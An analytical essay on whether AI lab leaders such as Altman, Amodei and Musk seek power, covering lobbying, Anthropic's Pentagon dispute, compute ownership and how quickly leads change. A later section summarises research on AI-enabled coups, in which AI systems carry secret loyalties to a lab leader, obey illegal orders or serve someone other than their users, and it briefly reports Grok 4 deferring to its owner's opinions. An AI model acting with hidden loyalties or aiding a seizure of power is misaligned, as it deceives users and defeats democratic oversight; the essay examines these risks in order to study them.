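In April 2026, three weeks before the trial, The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into whether Altman could be trusted. They interviewed more than a hundred people and read Sutskever's memos and the private notes Amodei kept while he worked at OpenAI. Many of their sources described Altman as someone who told people what they wanted to hear and wasn't bound by it afterwards. Amodei expressed much the same view in his notes. He now competes with Altman, but he wrote the notes before he had a company of his own.

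Altman answered a few days later in a blog post, shortly after an attack on his home. He admitted that he had avoided conflict in ways that hurt OpenAI and handled the dispute with the old board badly. But he was proud of refusing to give Musk the unilateral control Musk wanted. Sutskever's email supports this account, since in it he credits Altman with holding firm when the others wavered.

In the same post, Altman blamed a "ring of power" dynamic for how badly people in AI treat one another, after the ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels that gives its bearer great power and corrupts him. In his view, the idea of being the one to control AGI corrupts people, rather than AGI itself. His remedy is for nobody to have the ring, which he thinks requires sharing the technology widely and keeping democratic institutions in control.

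This theory fits the emails rather well. Musk feared Hassabis, Sutskever feared Musk and then Altman, and several of them ended up leading labs of their own. It is also convenient for Altman, because it spreads the blame across the whole industry and makes OpenAI's business of selling AI to hundreds of millions of people part of the remedy. But using ChatGPT doesn't give anybody a say in what OpenAI builds next. The remedy therefore depends mostly on its other half, democratic control, and on whether Altman accepts that control when it goes against his interests.

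### OpenAI and regulation

In his first email to Musk in 2015, Altman wrote that their project would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". A month later he suggested delaying a public letter on regulation until the lab was running, when he could present it as the thoughts of someone doing the work. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models and could revoke those licences.

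TIME reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk. OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its views and that it supported the law's aims. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the most expensive models and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote that such rules should come from the federal government, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, responded that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it when it was proposed. Musk supported the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

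Congress had passed nothing comparable to SB 1047, so the practical alternative to the bill was no binding rule, though one national law may well be better than fifty state laws. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Two years earlier, he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. He may have come to fear China more or learned how slow licensing can be, but OpenAI also had much more to lose by 2025.

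That autumn the lawsuit and the lobbying overlapped. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, a small non-profit that had filed a brief on Musk's side about the restructuring and was campaigning for SB 53, a new California safety bill that later passed. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home and that it demanded his private messages about the bill. He accused OpenAI of using the case to intimidate its critics. Kwon said the company had good reason to ask who was funding a group that had joined Musk's side, and Encode said Musk was not funding it. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and described saying so as a possible risk to his whole career.

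## What do Anthropic and Musk's xAI add?

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and Amodei left at the end of 2020, each convinced that the wrong people were running it. Both had warned about what could happen if a careless or power-hungry group built AGI first. Each then founded a competing company when he could have stayed out of the race. Their companies have since chosen to give up different things.

### Why Anthropic competes

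WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes Anthropic's founders as worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. That explains why he left, but not why he started an AI company rather than a small institute to study other companies' models.

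In a 2023 statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic explained why it builds large models. The company expects powerful AI to arrive whether or not Anthropic exists. Some dangers appear only in the largest models, so researchers need such models to study them, and a lab has to pay for the models. Amodei adds that a careful lab can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its precautions because customers and recruits like them.

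The last step matters a great deal to the argument. In the earlier example of a leader deciding whether to enter the race, his lab had a 0.2 chance of winning and was safer than its rivals, by 0.8 to 0.6, but his entry made everyone hurry, which cost 0.05. Entering lowered the chance of a good outcome from 0.60 to 0.59. Suppose his example also makes the rivals more careful, and raises their figure from 0.6 to 0.65. The chance of a good outcome is then

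0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.63

and he should enter. On these invented numbers, his influence on other labs does as much good as his own chance of winning.

Anthropic has had some influence of this kind. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which called for stricter safeguards as its models gained more dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months.

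Anthropic's critics reply that it made the other labs hurry, and the best evidence for this dates from when it was holding Claude back. Anthropic says it trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. That was a sacrifice, since Claude might have become the first famous chatbot. But Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic and told their staff to launch one within weeks, which led to the release of ChatGPT. If the report is right, Anthropic sped up the race even though it wasn't selling anything.

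Anthropic has sold a great deal since then. TechCrunch obtained a 2023 pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Investors would find this attractive, but it describes the concentration of power that worried people about OpenAI. On Mowshowitz's reading of the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. ABC News reports in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) that the non-profit evaluator METR found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

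Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, told Hindustan Times that the lab leaders were well-meaning people "trapped in this race to the bottom". But Anthropic's founders chose to enter the race when fewer companies were competing.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US defence department and was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the department demanded permission for "all lawful use". Anthropic refused to let anyone use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Four days later Hegseth formally declared it a supply-chain risk. The department then had 180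 days to remove Claude from its systems, and its contractors could no longer use Claude in defence work.

xAI, OpenAI and Google signed agreements for classified use, and Nolan calls Anthropic "the only outlier". Amodei says he risked the company's future. The contract itself was small for a company that took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, but many large businesses do some work for the military, and in February nobody knew how many would drop Claude altogether.

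The refusal may have benefited Anthropic. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days, and the appeals court later noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since its exclusion. But a sacrifice is evidence of motive because of what the person expected to lose, and Amodei can hardly have counted on gaining from a fight with the president.

The refusal is stronger evidence against greed than against a wish for control. If Anthropic had signed, the government would have decided how to use Claude. By refusing, Anthropic kept some say in that decision, and it was trying to exercise power, in Dahl's sense, over an army.

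Two of three judges on a federal appeals court in Washington saw this as a danger. On 25 September they upheld the designation because the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". But they held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

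Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against saboteurs and that a contractor openly enforcing its own terms is not one. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California had struck down a parallel designation under a narrower law. She found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

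In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

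The uses Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers, would both help a government rule people without their consent. So if Anthropic exercised power here, it did so to limit someone else's power. A leader who merely enjoyed being close to power would have had good reason to sign.

### The promise to pause

Three days before Trump's announcement, Anthropic weakened a promise that limited its own power. Its 2023 policy had committed it to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Under the new version, Anthropic would consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the commitment, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a published plan for improving safety.

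Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued in the policy that if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful will set the pace. This reasoning applies the belief that one's own lab is the safest to a specific decision. It is coherent because, in the earlier race example, a lab that slows down alone does worse by its own estimate.

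But a promise to pause matters most when rivals refuse to pause. Anthropic had written the promise itself and could change it, and it dropped the promise weeks before announcing Mythos, the model it judged too dangerous for general release. Sutskever's objection to Musk in 2017, that sincere intentions might not survive success, also applies to Anthropic.

The six-week training delay in November is evidence for the other side, and it went further than some readers of Anthropic's prospectus expected. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own. When the shares began trading, Amodei said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, a promise he now has to keep under the scrutiny of public shareholders.

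### Leaving and staying

Some employees lost confidence in Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards, resigned in February 2026, about two weeks before the policy changed. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was more damaging because he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of the same recklessness. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and their case for competing depends on Anthropic being noticeably safer.

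Others agreed with Coxon about the danger and stayed. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, wrote that same week that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Drake Thomas, who works on safety there, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, according to Hindustan Times. That trade was hypothetical, but people who expect a catastrophe and believe they can make it less likely from inside have a good reason to keep working. Amodei reasons much the same way about the company.

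### Giving away money and keeping votes

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the November share sale, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which at $83 a share came to about $280 million. Amodei kept roughly 237 million shares, worth about $23 billion at the end of the first day of trading. If he honours the pledge at that price, he will give away more than $18 billion and keep more than $4.6 billion.

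Few people have promised to give away so much, though the promise has yet to be fulfilled. But the pledge is weak evidence of whether he wants control, because the founders' control doesn't depend on their wealth. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and has no economic value. A company owned by the seven founders holds that share, so they could give most of their ordinary shares to charity and still outvote everyone else on those matters.

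Amodei can also vote about 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money set aside for charity.

This arrangement would suit a founder who loved being in charge as well as one who feared that shareholders would make the company drop its precautions. It does at least spread control among several people, so Amodei lacks the sole control that Sutskever feared Musk would get. According to Financial Express, each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the special share, so Amodei needs three others to agree with him, one of whom may be his sister. An outside trust chooses most of the directors, although Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule it.

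### The "god in a box"

On 25 November, six days after trading began, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that many people at Anthropic believed humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources described the opinions of some employees, and she did not report any company plan to do this. She also cited an old slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

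Most of the remarks by Amodei that she quoted are narrower than this. He had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI once it was better at them, that AI systems might one day direct laboratories and give orders to human researchers, and that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies had them. The broadest is in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he imagines an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. He offered this as one possibility and added that the AI's judgement could derive from human values. Even so, whoever decides what to reward in people has enormous power over them.

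Amodei called the claim that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd". In a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full, he wrote that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", even if AI would govern more efficiently. He distinguished government by AI from letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug, on which he has mixed views. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) said he had not addressed his earlier remarks, but he did defend the one about weapons, pointing to his fight with the Pentagon. He did not address the one about the economy.

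Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. He also cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety favour a handover. The estimate covers a whole community, so it can't show what Amodei himself thinks, but it makes Mills's account of the staff more believable.

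The people who train an AI choose its values, so handing power to Claude could give Anthropic's founders more lasting influence than any political office. A founder who wants a machine to rule in his place may therefore still want power for himself. Amodei seems to see this, since he wrote that his published warnings against labs usurping power also apply to a lab that takes power and gives it to an AI.

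Amodei's loudest critics were competitors. Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future", and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, rejected any "handover" of society. Amodei replied that they were repeating slogans while selling products that automate as much as his. He has a point, but his own company is handing over more work to AI than most. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code in September. Amodei says he wants limits on AI building AI, and doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

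Musk has repeated the warning that people will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, even though his company xAI is trying to build one.

### Musk's return

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada earlier that month. The obvious suspicion is that he wanted time to catch up. When he launched the company in July, he explained that he would pause advanced AI if he could but didn't think it was realistic. Two years later he said the choice was to be a spectator or a participant.

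Musk presented xAI's aim of understanding the universe as a safety plan as well as a scientific one. He argued that an AI that is as curious as possible will want to keep humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. This argument relies heavily on curiosity, which may not be enough to protect people, since biologists find mice interesting and still dissect them.

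xAI began as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up this status by May 2024, just as Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its public purpose. In February 2025 he led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, which its board refused. The next month he merged xAI with X, his social network, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined company. According to WGCU, SpaceX then raised $75 billion when it listed in June, a record until Anthropic broke it.

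Musk said he wanted to build data centres in orbit because AI would soon need more electricity than the Earth could easily supply. SpaceX has the rockets to launch them. A scientist who wanted more compute might make the same plan, but the plan also leaves Musk in charge of a frontier lab, a social network and most of the world's working satellites. Before the merger he had about 42 per cent of SpaceX's shares but about 79 per cent of its votes, according to a filing with the US communications regulator.

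In January 2024 Musk wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI without about 25 per cent of the votes, enough to give him influence while still letting others overrule him. In 2025 he told Tesla's investors that he didn't want to build a "robot army" and then lose his influence over it. Someone worried about misuse could give these reasons. By his own standard, though, he had too much control of SpaceX, where he held about three times the share of votes he wanted at Tesla.

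Musk's influence can also reach the public without his asking for it. After xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison and others found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive subjects. xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with the company or its owner, and changed the model's instructions. If that explanation is true, Musk's views unintentionally influenced the answers people received from a "truth-seeking" model.

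### Who acts as if his hands were safest?

Both founders entered the race because they distrusted the people already in it, as the "safest hands" account predicts. But a leader who really believes his lab is the safest should also take unusual care, and Musk's record on this is poor. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. xAI published some the following month. Two weeks after the SpaceX merger, half of xAI's twelve founders had left, so it had also lost many of the colleagues best placed to argue with Musk.

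Anthropic fits the account better. It has taken more precautions than xAI, and it dropped its promise to pause rather than risk falling behind. But it hasn't always put staying at the frontier first. It held back the first version of Claude in 2022, refused the Pentagon's terms and delayed its training run in November. Each decision could have made it lose ground to labs it considers less careful, and a leader who feared only a rival's victory would have avoided all three. Amodei kept control of the company after all three, and he hasn't yet had to choose between that control and his principles.

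Musk may even be helping a rival. The website The State of AI reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for compute through 2029, though nobody has confirmed the figure. If Musk's main fear were somebody else winning, he would be foolish to rent Amodei the chips, unless he trusts Anthropic more than OpenAI or needs the money to catch up with both. If the report is right, Amodei has made his careful lab depend on a competitor who could decide not to renew the contract.

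## How could power held by a few labs lead to catastrophe?

Like Anthropic, OpenAI depends on other companies' chips and rents nearly all the computing power it uses. The leaders of both labs therefore have a lot of power over their customers but would lose most of it if their suppliers cut them off. People who fear that concentrated power will end in catastrophe are mostly worried about a later stage, when AI is far more capable and a very small group can use it without anyone else's cooperation.

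### Who has the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and that around three quarters of Google's share runs on chips it designed. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent. Its data miss some owners, but those owners would have to be very large to change these shares much.

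Owning chips is different from using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five labs had in use in December 2025, counted in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip:

| Lab | Best estimate (millions of H100s) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
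| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

A lab with a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its budget for 2025.

Even so, no lab is close to a monopoly on AI compute. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, and the five labs together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. But much of the rest belongs to the same five cloud companies. One of them, Google, owns the most compute and is also the parent of a frontier lab. If suppliers are the main check on a lab leader, they restrain Google's leaders much less than they restrain Altman or Amodei.

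### How long a lead lasts

Labs also overtake one another quickly. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into an index of model capability. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led the index for 352 days. From then until June 2026, 17 other models took first place, typically for about seven weeks. In June 2026, the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less than a third of a point apart, far too close to say which was better.

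The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which makes the race sound closer than it was, because the count includes times when a company's new model overtook its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and lost it 96 days later to o1, another OpenAI model, which kept it for 98 days, so OpenAI led for more than six months straight. The index also leaves out models that labs use privately, such as the one that wrote OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, so a lab could be well ahead for months before outsiders knew.

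Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. By a stricter test, the gap was six months. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests their makers haven't seen and because the leading labs don't always release their best models.

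### Access by invitation

A lead gives a lab more power when its model can do something dangerous, because the lab has a good reason to keep most people from using it. Before Anthropic released Mythos to the public, it let chosen partners use a preview to find and fix software faults through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI found many of them.

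This was probably a good use of the model, because an attacker could have used the same faults to break into computers. Giving defenders a head start is sensible, but it was Anthropic that decided who got one.

OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra in September. It classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber danger and limited access to the model's full abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI wrote the danger scale, applied it to its own model and chose the testers. Few people would want OpenAI to give everyone a powerful hacking tool, so the objection is mainly that a company made the decision.

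Governments have also had to learn about upcoming models from the labs. Axios reports that Altman mainly used his White House meetings in summer 2026 to preview the capabilities of Astra, an unreleased model that his company planned to sell.

Amodei said on a podcast that he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few companies have gained, "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). He also said that the few people who lead these companies are there by chance. Their power is limited for now, because a lab leader needs investors to pay for next year's chips, a cloud company to supply them, and a government that lets the lab operate. Nobody could take over a country with rented chips and a lead of a few weeks.

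### Why rulers need other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how these limits might disappear. (Forethought is a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI.) The paper begins by noting that even dictators need soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their policies, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can refuse and sometimes does.

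In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers in a crisis mostly want to be on the winning side and to avoid killing one another. In a mature democracy, each soldier expects the others to stay loyal to the constitution, so hardly anyone will follow a general who wants to seize power. Rulers who seize power still need cooperation afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it returned the country to more democratic rule.

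AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Davidson and his co-authors describe systems that don't exist yet, which would surpass the best human experts at skills such as strategy, persuasion and weapons research, and could control both computers and robots. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain.

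They give three reasons why such systems would make a coup more likely. One is that AI workers might be loyal only to the leaders of the institution that uses them. OpenAI's staff, who forced the board to take Altman back in 2023, could equally have forced him out, because he needed them. A chief executive whose researchers were mostly AI systems would have much less to fear from resignations. The change would be more dangerous in an army, because a machine built to obey its commander would carry out illegal orders that human soldiers can refuse.

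Power held by a few labs could lead to catastrophe even if nobody plans a coup. Leaders like obedient staff for ordinary reasons, and a government at war may be too rushed to debate what its AI systems should refuse to do. Rules for what they should refuse are also hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, for example, the courts and the president may each claim that the law is on their side, and the AI systems would have to obey one of them.

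An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its users or the public while serving someone else. Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to build such a system. Today's models are too unreliable for this, and a lab's own staff would probably notice the attempt. But if AI systems come to do most of the work on their successors, fewer people will be in a position to notice.

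The third danger is that a few people could get exclusive access to abilities that decide who wins a political or military struggle. If everyone had AI of similar strength, rival groups could keep one another in check. Exclusive access would destroy that balance and make the other two dangers worse, because whoever had the best AI could use it to get loyal systems adopted or to conceal secret loyalties. Anthropic and OpenAI practise a mild version of this when they restrict access for safety. The safety argument will be stronger for more dangerous abilities, so access to those will probably be narrower still.

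Forethought illustrates all three dangers with a fictional character, Nathan Reeves, who runs a government AI project. He secretly makes his systems loyal to himself because he fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. When the president later tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves seizes power and promises a "more rational governance structure". He is much closer to the leader who thinks power is safest in his own hands than to someone who always wanted to rule.

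A coup of this kind could be catastrophic mainly because it might be permanent. Dictators have always had to keep their allies satisfied, and lost power when their allies deserted them. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce could dismiss even his closest supporters and set the AI systems to pursue his goals long into the future. If he ruled the country with the most advanced AI, he might also be able to dominate other countries.

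### Slower routes

A lab could become too powerful through business growth alone, without seizing power or breaking any law. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, and industries with costs like these tend towards monopoly. Suppose an AI company earns 1 per cent of a country's income, and its income grows by half every year relative to everyone else's. After twelve years it would earn more than half of the country's income. No company has ever done anything like this, and competitors, taxes and antitrust law would probably stop it long before then.

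Money also brings political influence. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should think and behave, Anthropic writes that commercial success gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. The other labs presumably hope for the same. According to Axios, four technology leaders published competing plans for how Washington should handle advanced AI within two weeks in July 2026. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body, under federal supervision, to test models. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, defended open weights, which help sell his chips. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting open weights. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips that China can buy. Zuckerberg wanted to spread access to AI.

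This was ordinary lobbying, and it was at least public. The leaders also disagreed with one another, so officials could hear the case against each plan. Such influence becomes dangerous when the companies agree on something that benefits all of them, or when the government no longer has anyone else to ask.

A state might reach that point by depending on a lab for work it can no longer do itself. The Pentagon had other suppliers when it banned Claude, but still gave itself months to remove it. A government with only one adequate supplier couldn't have made the threat. If that supplier helped run its tax office, intelligence analysis and air defences, ministers would be reluctant to regulate or even investigate the company. The country would still hold elections and pass laws, but the lab would have a veto over some of those laws, whether or not its leader had asked for one.

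The slower routes are less frightening than a coup because they leave more time to react, but they may be harder to resist because each new contract can be reasonable on its own. Dominating a state this way would probably take companies much longer than improving their models. A lab could therefore gain some of this influence first and a decisive technical lead later, and the two dangers would then reinforce each other.

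### Lab leaders and heads of state

Heads of state already command armies, police and civil servants, so they may be more dangerous than any lab leader. Davidson distinguishes military coups from "executive" coups, in which an elected leader removes all the checks on his own power. His main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Mature democracies have been very good at preventing military coups but less good at preventing executive ones.

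In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that lab leaders and presidents each have one large advantage over the other. A lab has exclusive access to its own best models from the start, whereas a president would have to interfere openly in a company's work to get it. But a lab leader has no legitimate claim to command an army, so he would have to control military systems secretly and would face ruin if anyone found out. A president can do most of what he needs in public, and Davidson thinks current law might even allow military robots that simply obey the commander-in-chief.

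Davidson thinks the danger is greatest in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their rulers already hold much of the power without AI. He admits he sometimes feels hopeless about preventing it there.

On this evidence, a head of state is more likely than a lab leader to succeed in any given country over the next few years, because he starts with soldiers and legal authority. Lab leaders matter more if AI improves so quickly that technical ability outweighs both. They also matter as possible partners, since a president who wants obedient AI needs somebody to build it and can offer a lab leader protection from regulators or rivals in return.

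That is a reason to value disagreements between AI companies and governments. Anthropic limited the government's power by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon limited Anthropic's by excluding the company. Each accused the other of claiming too much power. The public was arguably safer than if they had got along, though it had no direct say in either decision. Researchers at Forethought warn for similar reasons against merging the leading labs into a single government project, which would put the best AI and the army under one person.

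### The companies' own warnings

Developers themselves name AI companies as a possible source of this danger. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei discussed authoritarian governments and then wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He pointed out that the companies control large data centres, know more than anyone about how to use their models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He thought they could use their products to "brainwash" those people, and that the way AI companies are run deserves a lot of scrutiny.

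Anthropic's constitution for Claude counts a group of people using AI to seize power illegitimately among the most catastrophic outcomes, and it says that this group could include "Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself". It compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes this passage and calls the constitution the most sophisticated document of its kind that a company has published.

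The constitution also addresses the subtler influence that worries Amodei. Anthropic writes that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The company therefore wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, never to manipulate people, and not to favour Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users.

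Critics have read these documents less generously. Quartz described Amodei's essay as an urgent warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". It also found an uncomfortable claim in the essay, that the prize is too attractive for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow down, which would include Amodei. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay published the same week, praises Claude's constitution as thoughtful but argues that it is not a constitution, because Anthropic "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow".

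Amodei gave up little by publishing his essay, so it is only about as good evidence of his motives as his speeches are. It is more useful as an admission that his company is a danger, which makes it hard for the company to call outsiders paranoid for checking it. Anthropic trains Claude on the instructions it has written for the model, and these may well stop a customer or a junior employee from misusing it. They offer much less protection against the few people with the authority to change them.

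### What might stop it

The obvious objection is that a government would intervene. Governments have courts, police and the power to tax, and data centres are large buildings that are hard to hide. The US government took only days to start excluding Anthropic from its supply chain over a contract dispute, and it would presumably react more strongly to a threat to its own existence. Two state attorneys general made OpenAI keep its non-profit in control.

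In those cases, though, the officials knew what the company was doing. When Forethought's report came out in April 2025, labs had no duty to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally. A government might learn too late that a lab had pulled far ahead, or might by then depend on that lab for the expertise to judge the danger. And if the head of state is seizing power, state intervention won't help.

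Another objection is that rival labs would keep one another in check, and the short leads in Epoch's data support this. If several labs have models of similar strength, none has exclusive access to anything important. Someone planning to take over through military AI would also find it harder if another company had supplied half of it. Forethought agrees that the risk is much higher with a single leading project but thinks it remains serious with several.

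Whether leads stay short depends on how evenly AI speeds up the labs' research. If AI eventually makes research ten times faster at every lab at about the same time, the open models that now trail by four months will trail by twelve days, and the difference in ability will be no larger than it is today. But if only the leading lab speeds up this much, four months of its work will equal forty months of everyone else's. So far, Anthropic's faster development hasn't given it a long lead over OpenAI, but a tenfold speed-up might arrive less evenly.

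Open weights could also keep a lab from getting far ahead of its competitors. Axios reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, reached frontier-level performance in July 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that Kimi K3 and another open model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the same programming tasks that had made Anthropic rich. If they are right, the gap has narrowed since Epoch measured it in the spring. A lab would find it harder to exploit customers or blackmail governments that have a good free alternative.

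Open models are a less reliable check on this power than they seem. Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that Meta's Llama models used to dominate the field, but the open models that attract attention now all come from China. Chinese companies could stop releasing their weights whenever they or their government chose. Amodei doesn't support banning open models, but he wants stricter controls on chips and on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Both controls would slow these competitors and so weaken a check on his own company. A free model is also of limited use against an opponent who has a million chips to run his own model.

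Releasing model weights openly could help prevent a dictatorship, but it could also make other disasters more likely. Huang and Zuckerberg worry more about a few companies controlling AI, while Amodei worries more about dangerous abilities becoming available to everyone. They may each be right about different abilities. A free model that writes good software reduces the labs' power at little risk, but one that designs biological viruses would be much more dangerous to release.

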